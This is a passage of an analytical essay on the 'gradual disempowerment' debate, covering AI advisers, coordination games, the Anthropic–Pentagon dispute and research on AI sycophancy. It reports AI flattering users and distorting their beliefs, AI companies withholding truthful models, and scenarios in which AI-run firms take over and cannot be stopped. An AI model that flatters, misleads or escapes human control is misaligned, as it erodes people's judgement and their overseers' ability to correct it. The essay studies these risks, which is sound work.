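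The commenter who listed the executions also offered a peaceful cause, which he considered less important. Some rulers who read writers like Voltaire sincerely came to believe that they should give up power. He called it a real danger that AI-written culture could similarly persuade leaders to hand over authority they could have kept. Of the causes the commenters proposed, persuasion is closest to the process Kulveit and Duvenaud describe, since it needs no rebellion and the rulers agree to the loss.

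### Whose instructions AI follows now

Kulveit asked Greenblatt whether he thought current AI systems were aligned with individual people at all. Kulveit's impression was that they weren't, and that nobody was seriously trying to make them so. The rules that AI companies publish for their models partly support this view.

In the December 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, root rules that nobody using the model can override come first, followed by system-level rules that OpenAI also controls. Instructions from developers, the businesses and people who build products on the model, come next, then instructions from users, and finally default guidelines that either group can change. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, "operators" who build on Claude, and users. Under it, Claude should generally trust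 them in that order, though the order is not strict.

Neither company gives governments a separate rank. If a ministry built a service on one of these models, it would be the developer or operator, and an official typing questions into it would be a user. If their instructions conflicted, the ministry's would usually prevail, within limits the AI company sets. This is roughly what Kulveit assumed when he wrote that institutional AI would serve institutions over their human representatives. Greenblatt could reply that a person at the ministry still writes the instructions and can change them.

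The limits do protect individuals to some extent. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests. It also wants Claude to refuse to help any group concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Its reason resembles the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. These statements describe what Anthropic wants its models to do, which is weaker evidence than how the models behave under pressure. Anthropic also says some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

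### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US military and Anthropic fought over who should set limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on being able to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose. On 27 February the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

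Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the designation was retaliation for its public criticism. Her ruling left the military free to reject Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, under a more broadly written law. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

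The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raises a possibility that Kulveit's fork leaves out, which is that government AI might answer partly to the company that made it. PJ Media's opinion column *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents. Anthropic built a version for national security work that could handle more of them, but kept its two restrictions. The Pentagon complained that commanders couldn't be sure the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it.

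This could encourage Greenblatt, since senior officials noticed that an AI system was not fully under their control, cared a great deal, and changed the arrangement within months. But the limit they noticed was an outside company's, written into a contract. They would have no such warning if the department slowly handed its judgement over to AI that always did what officials asked.

The case also supports Kulveit's claim that states will want AI that serves the institution. The Pentagon asked for a tool that would do anything lawful, and the law limits a government less when that government can influence what the law permits. A supplier that accepts those terms gives up its power to refuse, just as soldiers and officials would lose theirs if AI replaced them. However, individuals, chiefly Hegseth and Trump, made the decisions, and they were trying to increase their own control over the military's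 AI. If they succeeded, the more likely danger would be the one Davidson worries about, that a few people would have too much power.

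## The objection that aligned AI would warn people and help them coordinate

When Greenblatt argued that leaders wouldn't hand their organisations over to AI, he assumed that they would ask AI for advice first. He expects the same of people generally. If AI advisers predict that some way of governing would leave everyone powerless, he wrote, people will do something else. Davidson relies on the same idea, which has these steps:

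- People ask AI where things are heading.
- The AI can tell, and it answers truthfully.
- People dislike the forecast enough to want something different.
- They are able to change course, together if they have to.

Greenblatt made one reservation, which was that problems that need coordination might be an exception. The proponents have raised doubts about all four steps.

### The dispute in 2021

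Greenblatt credited the argument to Paul Christiano and to Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher. Both had made it four years earlier in comments on Andrew Critch's March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors use AI, instead of one. Critch, who studies how to ease AI races between companies and between countries, wanted to show how humanity could die out without any single person or AI system causing it.

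In his main story, about a "production web", firms adopt AI that recommends profitable decisions, and managers soon let it run their teams. Firms that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade with one another until they no longer need other companies. Their staff leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, the factories are too well defended to stop, and they go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

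Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition drives the outcome, whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted will catch up with the others, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her alone. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

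Kosoy replied that these disasters happen because the AI systems aren't aligned with their owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, since the outcome would be catastrophic by its own values. He also asked what choice the AI faced. If AI can secure electricity for factories, an aligned AI could work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners.

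Critch replied that the board would get its warning. In his scenario, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly so that members can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch thus concedes most of the sceptics' argument, and his own depends entirely on the boards failing to agree.

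Christiano didn't accept that such an AI was aligned. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision but drifts away from what she really wants. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work it would take to correct the AI in the meetings. If a few people could do it in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned and the boards were at fault for skipping the meetings, but if it took a large part of the effort that had gone into training the AI, Christiano's description fitted better.

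Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, because small imperfections add up. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. An AI that handles 9,999 decisions in 10,000 correctly will make about a hundred mistakes on average over a million decisions, and will almost certainly make at least one. But that product is the chance of making no mistakes, which matters only if one mistake would ruin everything. If people can recover from mistakes, an honest AI that reports them is a large part of the solution.

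Carl Shulman, another participant, made the version of the argument closest to Davidson's. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers did not lie blatantly about a coming extermination, their leaders would learn that they would die with everyone else. Shulman thought these leaders were few enough to reach a bargain and powerful enough to bear a large alignment tax while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

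Shulman expected reasonably effective single-single alignment to remove most of the danger, though he said this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. Critch put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. Neither offered a calculation. Shulman's reasoning is persuasive about extinction, because nearly all leaders want to survive, but the forecast they would get about gradual disempowerment would often be milder.

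### Who would ask, and what the adviser could say

Kulveit responded to Greenblatt by asking who the "we" was that would ask AI for advice and then do something else. He imagined someone asking an AI, which politely confirms that people are losing power and that avoiding this would take a massive reform of the government. The AI says it can't advise on anything like destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned systems are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead.

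The person in this joke gets a truthful warning that is no use to her. An AI company has good reasons to stop its chatbot from helping people overthrow governments, but a broadly worded rule could also block advice on legitimate campaigns. Most reform is legal, however, and an honest AI could still explain how to draft a bill or found a party, so Kulveit's example is strongest where legal routes no longer work. It also applies more to ordinary citizens than to ministers and chief executives, who could probably get an AI with fewer restrictions. If only these leaders got useful advice, the result would be the concentration of power that Davidson and Roger expect.

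Another doubt is whether an aligned AI could foresee a loss of human control. One commenter, setting out his understanding of the proponents' position, argued that developers will build AI that sells, which won't necessarily surpass people at everything and may lack skills that are hard to acquire through training. A forecast of next month's flour sales can be checked in a month, but a forecast of how much control people will have after thirty years of automation can't be checked in time to improve the model. An AI could therefore run a chain of bakeries very well and still be poor at predicting where the industry was going.

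Sceptics answer that if AI can't foresee the problem, people can't either, and nobody can usefully work on it now. This argument is hasty because people are already discussing the problem, and AI that is bad at thinking about it could still transform the economy.

A participant in the 2021 discussion described how honest but incompetent advice could lead to war. In this scenario, leaders hand military decisions to an AI that is good at many things but bad at bargaining with other AI systems. It makes threats that will trigger automatically, tells its leaders about them and sincerely persuades them that this is the best strategy. The threats then start a war that nobody can stop. Shulman thought that an AI powerful enough to hold such a position should forecast the risk reasonably well. The participant answered that leaders who had seen a system outperform people elsewhere might wrongly assume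 that it was also better at this, especially if they were in a hurry. Neither had evidence about how such systems would perform, but the example shows how an aligned AI could still give bad advice.

### The law of conservation of wisdom

Steven Byrnes doubts that hearing a truthful answer will make people want to act on it. His half-joking "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that is supposed to satisfy their preferences won't supply it. He also finds Christiano's opposing reasoning attractive, and argues both sides.

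Christiano's side holds that if someone is unhappy with how things turned out, and had chances to change the outcome, her AI can't have been aligned. Byrnes thinks this doesn't follow when a person's wishes conflict. The baker who wants to keep understanding her business may also want an easy life now, without gloomy conversations. If her agent respects her wish for an easy life and she ends up miserable, that doesn't show the agent ignored her preferences, because no agent could have satisfied all of them.

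Her agent can also influence which wish feels stronger. She will probably want more automation if it talks mainly about rising profits, and less if it talks mainly about a competitor who can no longer run his own shop. Both accounts could be true, so an AI that never lies can still change what she decides.

An obvious remedy is to build AI that prioritizes the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes agrees that this would be good, but says the wisdom would then come from the developers, who decided which wishes should count. He also argues that people who aren't yet wise would be deciding whether to build and use this kind of AI, and that working out which wishes deserve priority is a hard philosophical problem. In his view, an AI meant to make people wiser manipulates them by design, so they aren't fully in control and its makers have to get it right the first time. He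 offers some optimistic answers, including that the people who build the most powerful AI may turn out to be unusually wise, but he isn't sure he believes any of them.

Kulveit went further and said it is incoherent to imagine an AI that is both aligned with one person and wise. He thinks an AI that tries to work out what someone with conflicting wishes would want on reflection could reach almost any conclusion, including very bad ones. He admitted that existing AI systems already do a lot of this, sometimes with results that seem surprisingly sane. Somebody replied that people could simply instruct AI not to extend their values to conclusions that would get them tortured or killed. That would rule out the worst results but not a slow loss of influence.

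Byrnes's law is too strong if it means that advice from a preference-following AI is worthless, because a forecast can help someone who would act sensibly if she knew the facts. The law applies when people have the information and disregard it. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepted that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders already so often appoint or listen to bad advisers.

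Davidson replied that advisers might plausibly fail to give adequate warning of a future much worse than it could have been, but he found it less plausible that they would fail to warn people about dying or losing everything. This seems right, because it takes very little wisdom to respond to the news that one is going to starve, and more to respond to the news that life will be comfortable but nobody will be able to change much about it.

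Another sceptical reply is based partly on the strategy-stealing argument. If only 1% of people listen properly to their AI advisers, the others may lose their influence, but the 1% keep theirs. Human influence then falls to about a hundredth of what it was and stops falling. The 1% might even help others listen to their advisers.

Davidson considered the same possibility when he argued the other side, and he found the answers to it surprisingly convincing. If the value of the future depends on how much of the universe's resources go to something worthwhile, 1% of the resources may secure only about 1% of the possible value. Other people might use their resources to cause suffering. If a vote decides how to use space resources, a small minority will lose it. And some people's idea of a good future requires everyone to think it through together, which a minority can't do for the rest.

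### Whether there is time to act on advice

Krueger's point that firms can't wait for people applies less to asking for a forecast than to approving every decision. Greenblatt claimed only that people would, at some point, ask AI whether they were about to lose their power. A board could let AI run the company all year and spend one afternoon on that question while the company kept operating.

Acting on the answer could put leaders at a disadvantage, though. Krueger expects that decision-makers who reject a way of governing because it would disempower people will struggle to keep their positions. Greenblatt again appeals to self-interest, which he thinks will protect leaders' power without any agreement between them. He is right if an arrangement that preserves human control is also competitive. Otherwise, a leader who acts alone will fall behind, and leaders will need to act together.

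### Coordination as a repeated game

Davidson thinks aligned AI could warn people and help them coordinate. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power, because they would want truthful AI, could get it, and would learn from it what was coming. Few states lead in AI, and governments can regulate the few big AI companies. He also expects AI to help people make and keep agreements. He describes the leaders' situation as "very likely an iterated prisoners dilemma", which allows stable cooperation.

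In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, each does worse than if both had cooperated. Suppose two AI companies can either keep people in charge of important decisions or race ahead without them. The table gives one company's yearly payoff, in arbitrary units.

| | The other company keeps people in charge | The other company races |
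|---|---|---|
| It keeps people in charge | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 5 | 1 |

If the companies play once, both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept people in charge. If they play every year, each can promise to keep people in charge for as long as the other does, and to race forever once the other has raced. Whether this promise keeps them from racing depends on how much they care about the future.

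Let *w* be the value a company places on next year's payoff as a fraction of this year's. *T* is the payoff for racing alone (5), *R* the payoff when both cooperate (3) and *P* the payoff when both race (1). Cooperating for ever is worth R / (1 − w). Racing now brings T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + wP / (1 − w). Cooperation therefore pays if

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If *w* is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and racing is worth 6.5, so both companies keep their promise. If *w* is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and racing about 5.7, so the agreement collapses. A leader who might soon lose his job has less reason to care about later years. If he values next year at 90% of this year but has only an even chance of still being in office, his *w* is 0.45, below the threshold.

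An honest forecast can improve the companies' incentives. Suppose AI advisers convince both companies that whoever races alone will lose control of its own AI, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5. Then each company prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Shulman had this situation in mind when he compared the incentive with the one to avoid nuclear war.

### Where cooperation breaks down

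The calculation assumes that each company sees at once what the other has done. Suppose instead that a company can race in secret for *k* years before its rival notices. The condition becomes

w^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the same payoffs, a two-year delay raises the lowest workable *w* from 0.5 to 0.71, a four-year delay to 0.84, and a ten-year delay to 0.93. Human control is easy to fake. For example, two companies might both report that a manager approves every major contract, even though the manager at one of them has stopped reading the contracts.

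A single betrayal might also end the game. If racing has a probability *q* of producing a lead that nobody can reverse, and the winner then receives 5 every year, cooperation requires

w ≥ (T − R) / ((1 − q)(T − P))

If *q* is 30%, *w* must be at least 0.71. If *q* is 50%, *w* must be 1, so cooperation fails for anyone who values next year even slightly less than this one. This is less of a problem for Davidson's argument when it is applied to gradual disempowerment than to a coup or a race to build the first superintelligence, because a company that automates its accounts a year early is unlikely to gain a permanent advantage.

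It suits the argument less well in the number of people involved. If each of four leaders has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, and they decide independently, the chance that all four keep it is 81%. For 20 leaders the chance is 36%, and for 100 it is under 1%. Arguing the other side, Davidson describes hundreds of senior people in AI companies, governments and boardrooms, with democratic checks and balances making agreement harder. Shulman would answer that agreements don't need everybody, since a few strong governments can impose rules on the rest.

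Coordination works for large, visible things such as data centres. Gradual disempowerment also involves competition between small firms, between employees, between political parties and between cultures. An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't stop two bakeries in the same street from automating to compete with each other, unless governments also passed and enforced laws on how bakeries use AI. Davidson is right that governments can regulate companies, but each further level of competition needs its own rules.

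Another obstacle Krueger raised is that cooperation usually produces gains the parties have to divide, often with no obviously correct way to do it. Suppose two countries could together save $100 billion a year by slowing down. One wants to divide the savings by population and the other by current computing power. Both would be better off with either division than with no deal, but each can gain by holding out for the one it prefers. This problem is easy to miss in the repeated game because the two companies in the table are identical, so an equal split looks natural.

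Kosoy argued in 2021 that an AI aligned with one user could itself work out how to cooperate with other AI systems, and that even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to become cooperative if it thought others might do the same. Critch wanted researchers to study bargaining between AI systems directly. Shulman doubted that such technical work would help much, since capable, aligned AI could do it later. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI. If he is right, aligned AI might come too late to help with some of the decisions where it was most needed.

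Davidson also describes a problem of trust between the AI advisers. To confirm that another country's AI would keep an agreement, one country's AI would have to inspect the other's code and training data for anything hidden. The second country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the first. Neither AI could check the other until it had been checked itself, so the two countries would never agree to build AI together. They could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on things that are easier to inspect, such as the number of chips in a building. That might be enough for an agreement to slow AI development, but not for one that depends on what an AI is trying to do.

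In the same passage, leaders refuse mutually beneficial deals because they think the other side has done terrible things, as in the wars between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine. An honest forecast wouldn't remove that resentment. Davidson also notes that the leaders in this scenario wouldn't die but would only fail to use the universe for anything people value, so they have little selfish reason to give way.

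He granted that coordination might be hard, "for all I know", but expects power to be concentrated enough to make it easier. If leaders can't agree, he suggests they could go into a bunker or have their brains scanned while the competition continues without them, then take charge of the resources their AI has won. This would work only if alignment had gone very well, because the AI would have to stay loyal while nobody was watching, and it would not help people outside the bunker.

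### Companies that stop offering truthful AI

This objection assumes that truthful AI is available. Davidson challenged that assumption when he tried to argue that everybody could lose power even after researchers had solved alignment. In his argument, developers would know how to make AI truthful but might not sell truthful AI.

In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, their choices and their political side, and the market follows that preference because hard truths annoy people in the short term. Developers also notice that truthful AI makes their products look bad, for example by explaining what people lose by relying on those products, so they stop offering truthful AI on certain topics. They don't want to admit this internally either, and eventually their own staff and owners have no truthful AI to consult. Governments likewise want AI that justifies their decision to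 compete, and nobody receives a warning as disaster approaches.

Some companies might adapt a developer's model to make a truthful version, but Davidson imagines the developers refusing to supply those companies. In this scenario, even if a few truthful systems survived, most people would treat their warnings as political attacks and ignore rigorous studies comparing the systems. The popular systems would be accurate wherever users could check, and wrong mainly about the distant future.

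Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely to be a large risk. AI has to be truthful on questions that people can check, and he thinks that truthfulness might well extend to questions they can't. Employees have strong reasons to want the truth. He didn't expect market pressure against truthfulness to be so strong that AI couldn't even mention gradual disempowerment. A company could also keep a truthful model for its own use.

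The weak point in this defence is the hope that an AI that is truthful on questions users can check will also be truthful on questions they can't. A company that trains its AI on user approval rewards accuracy about train times, because users find out when the times are wrong. It doesn't reward accuracy about the year 2050, and it may reward inaccuracy if users enjoy cheerful answers. The private truthful model also helps only the people inside the company, which again suggests that a few people would keep power while the rest lost it.

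### Flattery in existing assistants

Existing assistants already show some of the pressure that Davidson describes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its later report, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

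The episode supports both sides. Training on approval produced flattery that the company's measurements didn't detect. But the flattery was so crude that people noticed, and the company was embarrassed into correcting it. Milder flattery might have passed the same tests and gone uncorrected.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, and in one of them people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were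 more willing to use it again.

These experiments measured the effects of short conversations about quarrels between individuals, so they provide little evidence about how a president would treat a forecast. But they show that customers can prefer advice that serves them worse, as Davidson's scenario requires. They also support Byrnes, since participants got something they liked from the AI and came away with poorer judgement.

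The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. It used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, leave her with value judgements that weren't really her own, or lead her to act against her values. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting her, or wrote personal messages that she seemed to send word for word.

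Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues found that the problem had become more common over time. Their study mostly measured the potential for harm and covered only one company's assistant, so it can't show how much influence people have actually lost.

The ratings matter most for the advice argument. Users rated conversations with greater disempowering potential more highly than others. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had acted on the AI's value judgements or scripted messages, which suggests that people can recognise some bad advice afterwards. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Greenblatt's argument depends on people disliking where things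 are heading, and these users apparently did not.

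## The objection that the problem can be left to later AI

Someone can doubt that people would act on honest advice from AI and still think it is too early to work on gradual disempowerment. The argument for waiting is only about when the work is worth doing. It could be right even if people had to do most of that work themselves, because by then they would know what was going wrong.

### The case for waiting

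In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that takeover and coups are urgent because people may recognise the danger only when it is too late to respond. Powerful AI systems or powerful people would also be pushing for a bad outcome, so resistance might fail. Gradual disempowerment would be slower, and he thinks people could study it as it happened and respond much more effectively than they could today. They could also use powerful AI unless it was severely misaligned, and he takes the scenario to involve milder faults without deliberate sabotage. If everybody were about to lose everything, they would all have a huge incentive to prevent it. He told Krueger that the problem would be worth focusing on while it was happening, but he wasn't sure it was worth focusing on in advance.

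Whether he is right depends on how much better the later work would be and how much people would lose for good in the meantime. Suppose that later work achieves *m* times as much as the same work today, provided that capable and helpful AI has arrived. The chance that it has arrived is *p*, and if it hasn't, the later work achieves nothing. By then, a share *s* of the harm has become irreversible. Waiting is better if

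p × m × (1 − s) > 1

The table shows how much irreversible harm people could accept before waiting became a mistake.

| Later work achieves | Limit on *s* if helpful AI is certain to arrive | Limit on *s* if it has an even chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 50% | waiting never pays |
| 5 times as much | 80% | 60% |
| 10 times as much | 90% | 80% |

Davidson gives no figures, but his argument amounts to claiming that *m* is large and *s* is small. Even if he is right, some work can't wait. For example, someone has to test a tax office's staff now if we want to know in 2036 how their ability to work without AI has changed over ten years.

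He also assumes that people would notice the harm as it grew. They might not, since wages in Kulveit and colleagues' economic model rise for a while before they collapse. According to Social Europe's *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, regulators may also miss the harm, because the EU's AI Act assesses systems one at a time, while institutions lose their capacity through the combined effect of dozens of unremarkable systems. Environmental regulators learned to measure the total load of a pollutant instead of testing each source in isolation, but AI regulators have yet to do the same. Takeover might also give more warning than Davidson allows, since Anthropic learned of serious misalignment from cybersecurity incidents that fell far short of a takeover.

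A commenter on Davidson's notes reported that somebody had called the proponents' view "indefinite pessimism", and thought the phrase apt because the view gives a robust reason to expect trouble without specifying its form. Another participant compared it to playing a chess master, whose moves are unpredictable but who will clearly win. This vagueness supports the case for waiting, because nobody can prepare a detailed defence against an unknown harm. But people can limit how much they stand to lose without knowing what form the harm will take, and they have to do so before it begins.

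### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit borrowed the term "shell game" from an essay about alignment plans in which the hard part is always in some component that nobody is discussing. He applied it to people who look to the state to rescue the economy and to culture to rescue the state, and found the habit especially common among specialists in one of these areas. Their tools are sophisticated but depend on assumptions about the rest of society that gradual disempowerment would undermine.

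Alignment researchers tend to tell Kulveit that either aligned AI will solve gradual disempowerment later or everyone is doomed anyway. He is tempted to ask whether people are supposed to stay in control by doing exactly what AI tells them. He admits that this is a strawman, and that better thinking may be able to solve gradual disempowerment as it does other problems.

His serious reply is that a company or government will probably build the helpful AI, and that it won't faithfully represent any one person. By the time it is built, weaker AI will have spread through that institution, making people less relevant to it and changing its incentives. Leaving the problem to later AI therefore means relying on an institution that the problem has already affected.

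This is a good reply to anyone who pictures later AI as a neutral outside expert. It is weaker against Davidson, who expects leaders to keep their wealth, formal powers and access to truthful AI, and asks why all of these would fail together. Kulveit gives reasons to think help is less likely to arrive in a usable form, but none to think the chance is close to zero. Duvenaud, his co-author, accepts that agents aligned with one person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem. Such agents might protect only their own principals' positions.

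Kulveit also describes a "flinch". A researcher follows the argument about jobs but gets absorbed in details of the economic model, such as whether machines will ever outcompete people at giving massages, and never reaches the arguments about the state or culture. Others decide they have heard the argument before, for instance from Christiano. Kulveit partly attributes this to incentives, because careers and funding in AI safety have grown up around other ways of thinking about the risk. He guesses that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously, and says he doesn't know what is really going on.

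One commenter thought he was overcomplicating things. This person had stopped after the paper's summary because they expected power to be more concentrated and AI to improve faster. Another said that researchers have much more to read than they have time for, and that people quickly dismiss new big-picture theories about AI and civilisation because most are bad. This second commenter predicted that making the arguments 50% better would win few extra readers, whereas a strong recommendation from somebody prestigious would convince many. When somebody objected that the paper's introduction takes no more than ten minutes to read, the commenter replied that even ten minutes is a lot. The commenter had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and hadn't found it easy, despite knowing the authors and much of the related work.

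Most people who ignored the paper probably did so because reading it takes time and effort. There is also some evidence that people dismiss gradual disempowerment because they have many ideas about alignment and none about this problem, since one participant who works on technical alignment admitted to that impulse. But neither explanation undermines the arguments of Roger or Davidson, who engaged with the paper and gave their reasons. Those reasons can be sound even if Roger and Davidson would like them to be true.

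### What later AI may be good at

Developers train AI mostly for work that customers will pay for and that somebody can test. Someone who prioritizes gradual disempowerment can therefore agree that later AI will be very capable in some respects and still expect its help to come too late. If AI becomes very good at writing software and persuading people years before it is any good at designing institutions, it will replace workers and change public opinion before it can help people work out what their governments and laws should look like.

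In a 2026 study, Chen and colleagues' agents surpassed experienced safety researchers at repairing failures that already had benchmarks. This supports the first half of the argument, that AI will be brilliant in some respects, but not the second, because the study didn't test the agents on designing institutions.

Later AI may be weak at designing institutions because developers can improve a skill fastest when somebody can check the results quickly. A fundraiser knows within minutes whether a person has donated, but it would take decades to find out whether a new constitution had kept citizens influential.

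Sceptics can reasonably reply that if AI stays weak at designing institutions, institutions will still need people who can do it, and those people will keep some influence. But they would be a small group that excludes most workers and voters, so this is a better reply to the worry that everyone will lose power than to the worry that power will become concentrated.

The delay may also be short enough not to matter. Suppose that people permanently lose a tenth of their remaining influence each year, and that later work would be five times as effective as work done now. If useful help arrives after four years, people have lost 34% of their influence, but waiting would still have been right even if the chance of help had been only 50%. If it arrives after ten years, they have lost 65%, and waiting would have been right only if that chance had been above about 57%.

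### Losses that are hard to undo

The value of *s* depends on which losses people could reverse once they noticed them. Skills are slow to rebuild. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* raises the concern that students who never learn to construct an original argument will be unable to supervise AI systems, and that firms will have less reason to hire juniors once AI does their work. A firm that wants experienced staff in ten years has to hire beginners now. If it stops, it can't quickly undo the effects, and training new people would cost it money that its rivals were spending on AI.

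Bargaining power is harder to regain, because people need some of it to win back the rest. Mowshowitz lists strikes, rebellions and votes among the things ordinary people can threaten, and adds that they can also not be there to do the work. Those in charge know that they need people to do it, but only "for now". A railway union can win concessions today by stopping the trains, but it couldn't do so if AI drove them.

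A reader of Kulveit's follow-up post gave the example of Belarus, where large protests after a disputed presidential election had no effect on the rulers. The government still depended on its police. So protest can already fail when a government needs the loyalty of only some of its people, and a government that needed nobody's loyalty would have even less reason to listen.

Legal rights for AI would be difficult to withdraw for other reasons. AI systems that could own property and go to court could pay for lawyers and lobbyists, and many people might think it wrong to take the rights away. Here the argument for waiting favours the proponents, since legislators can still grant rights later but may be unable to withdraw them once granted. Waiting would be unjust, though, if AI systems already deserved the rights.

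Davidson himself considered a loss that would stay hidden. He imagined each human group accepting a bargain that raises its relative status by 5% over 20 years and adds 1% to the chance of catastrophe after that. If ten groups accept and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is almost 10%. Much of the gain in status would cancel out, because the groups can't all rise relative to one another. Nobody would see anything wrong for 20 years, the period when people are supposed to be learning from events. Davidson expects most people to refuse, because they will expect very long lives and become more cautious once life is very good. But he recognises that economic pressure to deploy AI could make people more willing to take such risks.

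He also said he was confused about why people could never coordinate to take control back if AI wasn't seeking power. This is one of his better points. A ministry that regretted automating its work wouldn't have to overcome resistance from the AI to hire clerks again. Most of these losses would be difficult but possible to reverse. They would become irreversible mainly where people had also lost the money or political influence needed to reverse them.

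### Whether a handoff would be a loss

Davidson disputes the premise of these arguments that losing control to AI is harmful. He argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because what matters is whether the decisions are good for people or are what they would have wanted. A patient who lets a competent surgeon operate is more likely to get what she wants than one who insists on directing the operation. He therefore objects to proposals in the paper that, as he reads them, would stop AI from replacing people even after strong evidence that it is deeply aligned. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review similarly argued that disempowerment is fine if a better and smarter system replaces human control, and that people should judge the system by its properties, not by who holds power in it.

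Barnett's comparison with the aristocracy supports the same conclusion, since few people now want the nobles back in charge. But the people who benefited from the nobles' decline were human and could say so. If AI took over human decisions, it would be less clear who could judge whether the new system was better. Davidson's argument is strongest for handoffs that people can reverse if the results disappoint them, as a patient can change surgeons. For other handoffs, he needs much better evidence of alignment than anyone has now. In his exchange with Krueger, he accepted that people should plausibly demand more of AI than that it never seeks power.

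The argument for waiting also applies to handing power to AI. If people will understand AI much better in ten years, they have a reason to delay until then any transfer of power that they couldn't take back. During the delay, people will keep making mistakes that a good AI would have avoided, and competitors may not wait. But Davidson's case for leaving the problem to later AI still gives people a reason to work now on keeping handoffs reversible.

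### Problems that leaders can understand

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives a reason to doubt that leaders would respond in time. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to deploy AI until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy AI without solving them.

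Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value and may even do harm. Suppose leaders are waiting for researchers to solve a legible problem before deploying an AI, and don't know about a second, illegible problem. If researchers solve the first problem in two years instead of four, they have two fewer years to solve the second before deployment. Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

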